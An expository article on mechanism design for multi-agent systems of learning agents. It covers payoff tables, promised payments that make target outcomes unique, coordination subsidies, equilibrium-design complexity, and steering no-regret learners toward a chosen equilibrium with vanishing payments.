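# Designing the rules, messages and contracts of multi-agent systems so that agents learn the intended behaviour

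## Games, learning agents and what a designer can change

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, whose results depend on one another's choices. The agents may be people or firms, but increasingly they are programs, such as bidding algorithms, warehouse robots or language models that divide up a task. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead agents with their own interests to an outcome the rule-writer wants.

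That rule-writer is the designer, who sets the terms of the interaction and leaves the actions to the agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. It divides the designer's powers into a decision rule, which limits the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule, which attaches payments, rewards or penalties to those outcomes. The designer doesn't control what the agents privately know and do.

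Classical mechanism design mostly assumes that agents work out their best strategy before they play. Many artificial agents instead learn their strategy through repeated play, so the strategy they end up with depends on their starting point and learning method as well as on the rules.

### Two games

A game specifies the agents, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

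| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so it is a dominant action, meaning it is best for an agent whatever the others do. The column agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2, when both could have got −1 by cooperating. This game is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by taking an action that leaves all of them worse off if they all take it.

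In the investment game, two agents each decide whether to put money into a project that needs them both.

| | Invest | Don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Don't invest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No action is dominant here. Investing is right if the other agent invests and wrong if it doesn't.

### What counts as a solution

A strategy is a plan that specifies an agent's action in every situation it might meet. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both agents defect. The investment game has three: both agents invest, neither invests, or each invests with probability 1/3 and earns nothing on average. The investment game is a coordination game, meaning that it has several equilibria and each agent wants to match what the others do.

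At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, but the condition does not specify how agents would reach that point. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a designer who can only promise payments. They note that the case for expecting equilibrium play is especially doubtful when a game has several equilibria, so they assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. This much weaker assumption is enough to predict play in the prisoner's dilemma, but it rules out no strategies in the investment game.

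A designer can lead both agents to invest in the investment game by changing only the order of moves. Suppose the row agent moves first and the column agent sees its choice. The column agent could plan never to invest. Against that plan the row agent does best to stay out, and once it stays out the column agent loses nothing by keeping to its plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on an empty threat: if the row agent did invest, the column agent would have to turn down 2 and take 0 to stick to its plan. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because it must remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. The column agent will therefore answer investment with investment, and the row agent can foresee this, so both invest.

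Economists also classify rules by how many equilibria they allow. Under partial implementation, the wanted outcome is one equilibrium outcome, possibly among others, while under unique implementation it is the only one. When a designer accepts more than one outcome, economists speak of full implementation, which *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) splits into two requirements: every acceptable outcome is an equilibrium outcome, and every equilibrium outcome is acceptable. The investment game with simultaneous moves implements joint investment only partially.

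The same gap appears in less artificial settings. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) derives the cheapest contract under which it is an equilibrium for every team member to exert effort, but everyone shirking is also an equilibrium under that contract.

One reason not to always insist on uniqueness is cost. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) recounts the economist Eyal Winter's result that, in teams whose members make one another more productive, the optimal scheme that rules out the bad equilibria pays identical workers different amounts. Another reason is that the requirement can be too strict. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) describes full implementation as design for the worst case, and points out that many attractive goals are unachievable if every Nash equilibrium counts as a case. Some become achievable if the designer discards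 equilibria that real behaviour is unlikely to approach, but this requires her to know something about how her agents arrive at their behaviour.

### How learning agents choose their actions

In fictitious play, the oldest of the standard learning rules, an agent counts how often the others have taken each action, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and plays its best response. The agents' beliefs converge to Nash equilibria in some classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games where all agents share the same payoff (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). In other games, they may cycle forever.

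No-regret learners keep a different account. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. After $T$ rounds of a simple game it comes to

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,o_t)-u(a_t,o_t)\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action in round $t$, $o_t$ is what the others did, and $u$ is the agent's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. One common method adds up what each action would have earned so far and picks actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially in those totals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee pins down behaviour completely. Every round of cooperation adds exactly 1 to the agent's regret, so cooperation has to die out. In the investment game it pins down much less, because two agents that never invest have no regret at all: investing would have lost each of them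 1 every round.

A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally experiments by picking an action at random. In a simple repeated game, it moves the estimate for the action it just took a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the payoff $r$ it received: $Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,(r-Q(a))$. In longer tasks, the target also includes the estimated value of the next situation. Suppose two such agents had bad luck early on and now estimate the value of investing as below zero, so each invests only when it experiments. If each experiments in 10% of rounds and is equally likely to pick either of the two actions, its partner invests 5% of the time. A trial investment then has an average payoff of −0.85, which confirms the low estimate.

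Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can handle situations the agent has never met in exactly that form. Some methods train the network to predict values, as in Q-learning. Others train it to output action probabilities and shift these toward actions that brought more reward than expected. Garrido-Merchán stresses the difficulty that the other agents are learning at the same time. Experience an agent stored a thousand rounds ago came from partners that have since changed, and the convergence guarantees for one learner in a fixed environment no longer apply.

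Learning rules also differ in what information an agent needs. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, calls a rule uncoupled if the agent uses only its own payoff function and the history of play, and completely uncoupled if it uses only its own past actions and payoffs. Fictitious play is uncoupled, while basic Q-learning is completely uncoupled, so an agent can run Q-learning without knowing that other agents exist. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of a broad class leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents who randomise and remember two rounds can escape some versions of this result. Still, a designer can't count on a general-purpose learner to find an equilibrium whenever one exists.

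A language model given the payoff table or the text of a contract can respond to the rules in the first round, before it receives any payoff. An agent that learns by trial and error learns about a rule only through the payoffs it receives, so a fine for something it never tries, or a bonus for a combination of actions that never occurs, does not change its estimates. However, a language model may misunderstand a clause or react to wording that does not affect the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán lists the strategic analysis of language-model agents among the field's open problems. Nobody has characterised the strategies that prompts can produce, so an equilibrium among a sample of prompted agents may be a poor guide to the rest.

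### The one-third threshold

Suppose two fictitious-play agents play the investment game, and one of them assigns probability $q$ to the other investing. Its expected payoff is $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$ from investing and 0 from staying out, so it invests only if $q$ is above 1/3.

If both agents start with a belief of 0.4, both invest. Each sees the other invest, so their beliefs rise and they keep investing permanently. If both start at 0.3, neither invests, their beliefs fall, and the project never happens. The payoffs and the learning rule are the same in both cases.

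When the agents' initial beliefs are on opposite sides of the threshold, the outcome can depend on how much weight an agent gives its initial belief, which is not in the payoff table. Suppose the row agent starts at 0.4 and the column agent at 0.1, and each treats its belief as if it came from ten earlier rounds. The row agent invests and the column agent stays out. After two rounds the row agent's belief has fallen from 4/10 to 4/12, exactly one third, while the column agent's has risen only to 3/12. Whether or not the row agent invests at that tie, both beliefs are below one third a round later, and neither agent invests again. If the row agent instead gives its 0.4 the weight of a hundred earlier rounds, it keeps investing, the column agent's belief passes one third after four rounds, and both invest from then on.

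This is why a proof that a good equilibrium exists does not show that learners reach it.

Random errors can also determine which equilibrium agents reach, and they don't always favour the better one. For two-action games, *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) defines an equilibrium as payoff-dominant if it gives both agents a higher payoff, and risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Garrido-Merchán computes what happens when these are different equilibria, in a game where two hunters get 4 each for catching a stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 1 for hunting stag alone. The agents take turns to revise their choice and usually pick the action with the higher payoff. When mistakes are rare, they spend 99.995% of their time both hunting hare. That figure is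 exact for this learning rule and this game, but the calculation doesn't establish the broader claim that independent learners who keep exploring generally end up at the safer equilibrium.

In the investment game, the same kind of noise would help the designer, because investing is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Against a partner that flips a coin to decide, investing earns 0.5 on average. If a lone investor lost more than 2, staying out would be risk-dominant instead.

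Even the prisoner's dilemma has a selection problem when agents play it repeatedly. Suppose each agent values a payoff in the next round at $\gamma$ times the same payoff now. An agent playing grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Defecting first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so two grim-trigger agents are in equilibrium if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies an idealised version of value-learning agents in the repeated game and measures grim trigger's basin of attraction, roughly the share of starting points from which the agents reach it. For an intermediate range of $\gamma$, the share is between 1/16 and 3/4. Under some payoffs, patient agents that explore little reach cooperation from more starting points if they update their values gradually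 than if they replace them with each new estimate.

### What the designer can aim for, and what she can change

A designer may want to leave the good equilibrium where it is and only make it easier to learn, so that more starting points lead to it or agents reach it sooner. If a lone investor loses $L$ instead of 1, the belief threshold becomes $L/(2+L)$, so halving the loss lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/5. Agents that start at 0.3 now invest, though those that start at 0.1 still don't.

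A more demanding aim is to leave only one possible outcome. If the designer more than covers the lone investor's loss, investing becomes the dominant strategy and starting beliefs no longer matter, at least for agents that can work out or discover each action's payoff.

A designer may also want to steer agents toward or away from a particular behaviour, whether or not the original game supports it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, making learning easier doesn't help a designer who wants cooperation, because the agents would only reach mutual defection faster. She has to change the payoff for defecting. In other settings, the designer wants to prevent cooperation. For example, sellers who learn to keep prices high together are cooperating at their customers' expense, and a market designer would like them to defect.

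The designer can use several kinds of rule. She can promise payments, or let agents sign binding contracts that move reward between them. She can appoint a mediator, a third party that follows a publicly known plan to choose for any agent that lets it. She can open a channel for messages before play, or send each agent a private recommendation, which is the idea behind the correlated equilibrium. In an auction, she decides what the winner pays, what bidders learn afterwards, what happens when bids tie and who prevails in a dispute. Most of these rules need more than good drafting to work. For payments, Monderer and Tennenholtz explicitly assume that the designer can observe what the agents did and that the agents believe she will pay.

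## Promised payments that leave only one stable outcome

A designer who can promise payments but can't fine anyone names a sum for each agent under each combination of actions. She pays after seeing what the agents did. Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how much she must pay to be sure of the result she wants.

In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast provider and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. Sharing a provider halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. The designer wants the agents to use different providers, so she promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now dominant for agent 1, which gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 also chooses it, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 doesn't. In the same way, choosing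 the slow provider is dominant for agent 2. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the designer pays nothing.

### The price of an outcome

Let $U_i(x)$ be agent $i$'s payoff when the agents play the combination of actions $x$, and let $V_i(x)\ge 0$ be the payment the designer promises it for that combination. The promises implement a set of outcomes if agents with payoffs $U_i+V_i$ that avoid dominated strategies can only end up in that set. They are a $k$-implementation if the designer also never pays more than $k$ in total at any outcome such agents could reach. For a single outcome $z$, the lowest possible $k$ is

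$$k(z)=\sum_{i}\max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big],$$

where $z_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions in $z$. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by deviating from $z$ while the others stick to it. The designer has to cover that gain, because otherwise the agent would prefer to deviate. She also has to make $z_i$ the best action when the others do something else, which may take large promises, but those promises fall due only at outcomes the agents will avoid.

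In the investment game, neither agent gains by leaving joint investment, so the designer can secure it at a price of 0. She promises 1.1 to any agent that invests alone, which more than covers its loss and makes investing dominant. Both agents then invest, so she owes nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains 1 by defecting from joint cooperation, so the price of getting both to cooperate is 2. The designer promises a cooperator 1 if the other agent also cooperates and 1.1 if it defects. Cooperating then earns an agent 0 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and −1.9 against a defector, where defecting earns −2. The designer pays 2 to raise the agents' combined payoff, before payments, from −4 to −2. In practice she would want to pay slightly more, since an agent learning from its own payoffs has no reason to prefer cooperation when its partner always cooperates.

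The formula implies that implementing an outcome costs nothing exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. A designer can therefore turn partial implementation into unique implementation for free, as long as she can see the agents' actions and they believe her promises. The same is true of bad equilibria. A saboteur could promise 2.1 to any agent that stays out while the other invests. Staying out would then be dominant, so both agents would stay out and the saboteur would owe nothing.

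Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the result to random play. If the designer wants to share the fast provider fairly, she can flip a coin, privately tell each agent which provider to use, and promise a large payment to any agent that obeys while the other disobeys. Obeying is then a dominant strategy, so each agent receives 5 on average and the designer still pays nothing. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) describes related "network subsidies" for climate action, which correct the whole externality from network effects and cost the policymaker nothing in equilibrium.

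Promised payments can fail when agents have private information. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, an agent privately learns which of two games it is playing and should choose a different action in each. The designer sees only the action, so her promises must be the same in both games. To get the right choice in the first game, she would have to promise at least 7 more for one action than for the other. In the second game, she would have to promise at least 1 less for that same action, so no promises can produce the right choice in both.

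### Doubts, errors and rival promises

Suppose the agents in the investment game think the designer will keep her word with probability $p$. If she promises $v$, a lone investor expects $-1+pv$, so investing is dominant only if $v$ is above $1/p$. At $p = 1/2$, she has to promise more than 2, but she still pays nothing if the promise works. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same doubt raises her cost because she has to pay when both agents cooperate. Each agent needs a promise of 2 for joint cooperation, so she pays 4 instead of 2 if she keeps her word.

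If the designer leaves the promise at 1.1 but the agents think there is only a 50% chance she will pay, both staying out is an equilibrium again. The promise still makes investment easier to learn, because a fictitious-play agent now invests when it believes the other agent's probability of investing is above about 0.18, rather than above 1/3.

Only one agent has to trust the designer fully. If the row agent believes the promise, it invests, and a column agent that foresees or observes this earns 2 by investing too. The designer could also remove the doubt by depositing the money in advance, but she would have to tie up the largest sum she could owe, even if she expects to pay nothing.

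Trust makes no difference to agents that learn by trial and error. The two Q-learners that were stuck at not investing each experiment in 10% of rounds. The promise of 1.1 raises the average payoff of a trial investment from −0.85 to about 0.2, so they can now learn that investing is worthwhile. The designer pays about 0.1 per round while they learn. She keeps paying about as much afterwards, because each agent still stays out in 5% of rounds, usually leaving the other to invest alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz note the general risk that, if the system can fail, the designer may have to make payments she had not expected to make.

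They also leave collusion and competing designers as open problems, and their congestion example shows why collusion matters. With promises of 10, two agents that both choose the fast provider receive 16 in total, compared with 10 if they behave as the designer wants, so they gain by colluding if they can agree to split the money. Promises of 1.1 to agent 1 and 4.1 to agent 2 would also make the intended actions dominant, but colluding agents would then receive at most 8.1. A designer who makes promises larger than necessary because she expects never to pay them may therefore give the agents a reason to collude.

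Rival promises can do more damage. Suppose one designer promises an agent 1.1 if it is the only one to invest, and the saboteur promises 2.1 if it is the only one to stay out. Each agent now does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the two equilibria without randomisation, exactly one agent invests, the project fails, and the two payers owe a total of 3.2, although either promise would have cost nothing without the other.

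### Subsidies that ignore what the others do

The free promises all depend on what the other agent did, but many real subsidies don't. For example, a government might pay every firm that adopts a technology, however many others adopt it. In the investment game, a designer limited to such subsidies can offer the row agent 1.1 for investing. The row agent then invests whatever the column agent does, and the column agent invests without a subsidy because it earns 2 by joining. Joint investment is the only equilibrium, but the designer has to pay 1.1, and two identical agents end up with 3.1 and 2.

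Offering both agents the same subsidy would cost her more, because both staying out would remain an equilibrium unless she paid each of them more than 1.

*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) traces this pattern through several earlier results. In the "divide and conquer" schemes of Ilya Segal and others, the designer ranks the agents and offers each one just enough to make acting worthwhile if everyone ahead of it acts and everyone behind it doesn't. Winter's unequal rewards for identical workers follow a similar logic, although his designer sees only whether the project succeeds. Marina Halac and co-authors found conditions under which a firm raising capital from several investors should offer larger investors a higher return per dollar. In later work, they found that identical agents get identical rewards if the designer makes her offers privately, so that no agent knows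 its place in the ranking.

Heijmans achieves equal treatment differently, by assuming that agents are slightly unsure of the payoffs. The original investment game needs no subsidy under his scheme, so suppose instead that a lone investor loses 4, while joint investment still pays 2 each. Each agent has a private estimate of what staying out is worth, which is close to the true value but not exact.

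If an agent's estimate is low enough, it invests whatever the other does. An agent whose estimate is just above that range knows that the other's estimate is close to its own. There is therefore a good chance that the other will invest, which is enough to make it invest too. An agent with a slightly higher estimate can reason the same way about this one, and so on. A similar chain runs down from estimates so high that an agent stays out whatever the other does. The two chains meet at a single cutoff. An agent at the cutoff thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be on either side, so it expects the other to invest with probability 1/2.

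The designer only has to make investing worthwhile against that belief. If investing costs $c$ and a successful project pays $b$, each agent needs a subsidy of

$$s=c-\frac{b}{2}$$

to invest whenever staying out is worth less than 0. Here $c=4$ and $b=6$, so the subsidy is 1 each. A lone investor would still lose 3, so the subsidy doesn't make investing dominant for anyone. With more agents, an agent at the cutoff treats every possible number of other investors as equally likely.

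The total cost is 2, compared with just over 4 for subsidising one agent until investing is dominant. If the designer can also charge agents, she could pay the first just over 4 and charge the second just under 2 for taking part, for a net cost of about 2. This agrees with the general result in the working-paper version of *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, where the cost of treating agents equally converges to that of the cheapest discriminatory scheme when agents are identical.

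Heijmans also shows that a designer, who has to set the subsidy before knowing what staying out is worth, can pay too much. In this example, a subsidy of 3 makes the agents invest whenever staying out is worth less than 2, which is what joint investment pays them without the subsidy. With a larger subsidy, they will sometimes invest when both would have been better off staying out, not counting the subsidy.

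This scheme requires more of the agents than a promise that makes an action dominant, because they must either know about each other's subsidies and follow a long chain of reasoning, or learn in a way that has the same effect. Investing must also be dominant in some situations, because the chain starts there. If staying out is always worth exactly 0, two Q-learners that have settled on not investing will not switch, since a trial investment earns −2.7 on average even with the subsidy.

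### Checking that no bad equilibrium is left

The formula for $k(z)$ is easy to compute for a single outcome, but a designer who would accept any of several outcomes has a harder problem. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding the cheapest promises is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as games grow. This holds even with two agents and a budget of zero. For every unwanted strategy, the designer has to choose a wanted strategy that dominates it, and these choices interact.

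Monderer and Tennenholtz had already claimed the hardness result, along with a fast algorithm for a variant in which every wanted strategy must also survive. Eidenbenz and co-authors later found that the proof was wrong and that the algorithm could give promises that cost more than necessary. Chen and colleagues show that the variant is also NP-hard. The general problem stays hard with many agents, even if each has only two strategies and a payoff that depends on just three others. When the numbers of agents and strategies are both small, Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that solves the variant for a large class of games.

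*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that run indefinitely, such as robots moving around a warehouse. Each agent receives a payoff in every state the system visits and wants a high long-run average. The designer adds subsidies for particular agents in particular states, within a fixed budget, so that the system's behaviour satisfies a logical formula. Weak implementation requires at least one Nash equilibrium to satisfy the formula, while strong implementation requires that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium satisfies it. Every subsidy the designer promises uses up budget, even if the system never visits the state and she never has to pay.

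The journal version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difference between weak and strong implementation with two robots that shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each robot has two equally short routes, which pass through different middle squares. The robots never meet if they use different squares, but they can collide repeatedly if they use the same one. Both patterns are equilibria because the robots' payoffs ignore collisions, so weak implementation needs no subsidy. For strong implementation, the designer could reward one robot for using one middle square and the other robot for using the other, so that each prefers one route.

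How much harder the strong version is to solve depends on the language the designer uses to state her goal. With linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system behaves over time, both versions are PSPACE-complete, because reasoning in the logic is already hard enough to mask the difference. The difference shows with GR(1), a restricted form of that logic that can express the requirement that collisions eventually stop. Weak implementation is then NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed subsidy scheme and a good equilibrium. Strong implementation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. Even given the right subsidy scheme, the computer still has to rule out every bad equilibrium. These are worst-case results, and small systems may be manageable in practice.

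### Searching for incentives by gradient

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) avoids the search through equilibria by choosing one in advance. The method trains a neural network to turn a description of a problem into payments or taxes. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts the equilibrium of the resulting game. The method scores that equilibrium against the designer's goal and works backwards through both networks to find how the first should change its output.

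This needs an equilibrium that changes smoothly as the payoffs change, but Nash equilibria can appear and disappear suddenly. Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, which are distributions of private recommendations that no agent gains by disobeying. They also use coarse correlated equilibria, where an agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it. They accept any distribution in which no agent can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, and from these they pick the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, of which there is always exactly one.

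But this kind of uniqueness comes from the designer's calculation, and the agents can still play a different equilibrium. In the original investment game, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium (with no tolerance for gains from deviating) has both agents investing only 26% of the time and neither investing 37% of the time, but the fictitious-play agents described earlier would settle on always investing or never investing. With a promised payment of 1.1 to lone investors, joint investment is the only correlated equilibrium, so the designer no longer has to choose between equilibria.

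Thoma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, mostly with two agents and 2 to 16 actions each. In the first, a principal offers the agents contracts but sees only the result of their work. In the second, the designer taxes agents that choose machines for their jobs, so that the busiest machine finishes sooner. In the third, the designer looks for a game whose equilibrium matches a given target. The table compares the scores under the frozen network's predictions with those from an exact solver. The percentages show how often the intervention did no harm.

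| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Network's prediction | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: change in principal's payoff | Correlated | +0.25 (79%) | +0.05 (52%) |
| | Coarse correlated | +0.33 (83%) | +0.20 (75%) |
| Scheduling: change in busiest machine's finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) |
| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) |
| Target equilibrium: distance from target | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
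| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The average results improve on doing nothing in the first two tasks, and in the third they beat a simple baseline with a distance of 0.4. However, almost every score is much worse under the exact solver. With correlated equilibria, nearly half of the contracts left the principal worse off than offering no contract. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network may be exploiting errors in the second, and propose continuing to train the second on the games the first produces. A local search that started from the same contracts and was scored by the exact solver raised the average gain from 0.05 to 0.29, which shows that much better contracts were available nearby.

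None of these tests involved agents that learn. Thoma and colleagues justify their choice of equilibrium partly by noting that some no-regret learners converge to the set of correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. That result doesn't determine which equilibrium in the set the learners will approach, and a contract that works at the maximum-entropy equilibrium may fail at another one.

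## Payments that move learning agents to a chosen equilibrium

No-regret learners may approach any of several equilibria, so a designer who wants a particular one has to influence them while they learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) ask how cheaply she can do this with payments.

In their steering problem, the agents play the same game for $T$ rounds. The designer knows the game, including every agent's payoffs, and her target is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. She doesn't know how the agents learn, only that each agent's regret is at most $R(T)$, which grows more slowly than $T$. In each round, she offers every agent a payment that depends on what the agents do and lies between 0 and a maximum $P$. The agents' regret takes these payments into account.

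As $T$ grows, she must make the average payment to each agent shrink to zero and the frequencies of the game's outcomes approach those of the target. The second requirement concerns only what happens in play, so agents may plan anything for situations that the target never reaches.

### Steering a one-shot game

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The designer first promises to pay 1 to any agent that plays its target action when at least one other agent doesn't. This payment is at least as large as anything the agent could gain by deviating, and it costs the designer nothing in equilibrium, where every agent plays its target action.

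Obeying is now never worse than disobeying, but it may be no better, and a no-regret learner can choose freely between equally good actions. The designer therefore adds a small bonus $\alpha$ for obeying, whatever the others do. Agent $i$ receives

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if every agent obeys,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ obeys and another agent doesn't,}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ disobeys.}\end{cases}$$

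Obeying now beats every other action by at least $\alpha$ in every round. Each round of disobedience adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret, so it can disobey in at most $R(T)/\alpha$ rounds. If regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, $T$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the limit is 100/0.1 = 1,000 rounds. (Zhang and colleagues divide regret by $P+1$, which is 2.1 here, so a limit of 100 in their units would allow 2,100 rounds.)

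With two agents, each receives at most 0.1 per round from the bonus, plus 1 in rounds when only the other disobeys. Those rounds make up at most a tenth of the total, so each agent's average payment is at most 0.2 per round.

A larger bonus costs more when agents obey, while a smaller one lets them disobey more often. The best compromise is to set the bonus $\alpha$ in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, which gives 0.1 for 10,000 rounds. For 100 million rounds, $\alpha$ is 0.01, each agent can disobey at most 1% of the time, and the average payment is at most 0.02. The bonus has to shrink more slowly than average regret, because if $\alpha$ were $1/\sqrt{T}$, the limit on disobedience would be $T$ rounds, which would allow agents to disobey in every round.

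The investment game doesn't need the bonus, because an agent that leaves joint investment already loses 2. When the designer promises 1.1 to a lone investor, staying out adds 2 to an agent's regret if the other agent invests and 0.1 if it doesn't. If each agent's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, each can leave the other to invest alone at most 50 times, so the designer pays at most 110 in total. The Q-learners described earlier are not no-regret learners, because they never stop experimenting, so the designer never stops paying them.

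### Why a fixed total budget fails

The average payment per round can approach zero while the total keeps growing. In the general construction, the limit on the designer's total payment to each agent rises from 2,000 over 10,000 rounds to 2 million over 100 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable, because for any fixed total budget there are no-regret agents that the designer can't steer.

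The proof uses a simple coordination game, but the argument also works in the investment game. The agents begin by playing any equilibrium of the game with payments, which adds nothing to their regret while the limit $\sqrt{T}$ rises. After long enough, they stop investing. To disturb this, the designer has to promise a lone investor more than 1, and that agent then invests and collects the payment. This can happen fewer than $B$ times before the designer's budget runs out, after which the agents never invest again. Their total regret is a fixed amount, no more than the limit had reached when they stopped investing, so they count as no-regret learners.

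This is a worst case. The agents in the proof can exhaust a budget, but the result doesn't show that a common learning algorithm would do so.

### Games with several moves

When a game has several moves, the cost of steering depends on what the designer can see. Zhang and colleagues distinguish full feedback, where she sees each agent's whole strategy, from trajectory feedback, where she sees only the moves agents actually make. In both cases, the agents may learn from either kind of information.

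With full feedback, the designer knows what agents would have done even in situations that never arose. She pays a bonus for obeying, plus compensation that gives each agent the same incentives as if all the others had obeyed. A third term keeps the total payment from being negative. No payment exceeds 3, and obeying is again strictly best.

With trajectory feedback, no fixed maximum payment is enough for every game. Zhang and colleagues show this with a game for $n$ hunters. Each round, chance starts a joint hunt with probability $1/(n+1)$ and otherwise picks one hunter to choose alone. A lone hunter gets 1/2 for choosing hare and 0 for choosing stag. In a joint hunt, the hunters choose in turn, starting from a random hunter. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0. A hunter can't tell whether it is choosing alone or in a joint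 hunt.

All the hunters choosing stag is one equilibrium, and all of them choosing hare is another. If they are all choosing hare, a hunter that switches to stag loses 1/2 whenever chance picks it alone. The designer could pay it for choosing stag when picked alone, but she would then owe the same payment regularly in the stag equilibrium, so her average payment would not tend to zero. Otherwise, she can pay it only when it starts a joint hunt with stag and the next hunter chooses hare. That happens only $1/n$ as often as the hunter is picked alone, so the payment has to exceed $n/2$. With 20 hunters she would have to offer more than 10, although no hunter can earn more than 1 from the game.

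The designer can still move the agents to the chosen equilibrium if her maximum payment grows with the number of rounds. She pays everyone a small bonus if all agents obey. If any agent disobeys, she pays a large amount $P$ to those who obeyed. The proof is harder because obeying may not be a dominant strategy, and an agent's incentive to obey can depend on whether the others are already obeying.

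The guarantee also requires a very large number of rounds. If regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$ and the game has only ten possible endings, the theorem's condition that the bonus be at most 1 requires about 655 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to optimise such constants.

### Finding the target during play

A designer may have a goal, such as the highest total payoff, without knowing which equilibrium achieves it. She can compute the best equilibrium first and then steer agents towards it, but this is slow in large games. Zhang and colleagues also give a method that does both at once. The designer runs her own no-regret algorithm, which picks a plan of private recommendations each round. She scores each plan by how well it would serve her goal if everyone obeyed, minus a penalty for whatever agents could gain by disobeying. The penalty moves her choices towards the best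 plan that is also an equilibrium.

Recommendations are necessary if the target equilibrium involves randomness. Zhang and colleagues give a two-agent game in which both agents randomise in the designer's preferred equilibrium, and prove that vanishing payments alone can't steer the agents to it.

The table shows how the guaranteed limit on the average payment shrinks when regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

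| Setting | Largest single payment | Limit on average payment | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, known target | Fixed | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Several moves, full feedback | Fixed | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Several moves, trajectory feedback | Grows like $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Target found during play, one-shot game or full feedback | Fixed | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |

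Finding the target during play with trajectory feedback remains an open problem for games with several moves.

The experiments used four games: three-player poker, a smuggling game with bribes, a small version of Battleship, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The agents learned with CFR+, a standard regret-minimising algorithm, and the designer saw only the moves they made. Zhang and colleagues considered the theorem's settings too extreme for practice, so they fixed $P$ and adjusted the bonus according to how much disobedience they observed. In most cases, a $P$ of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target. Larger values worked faster but cost more.

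These results are much better than the theory guarantees. But the experiments in the four games used only one learning algorithm, so they are weak evidence that the method works for any no-regret learner. In a separate stag hunt, agents using an exponential-weights rule reached the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points, and vanishing payments redirected them to the better one.

### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

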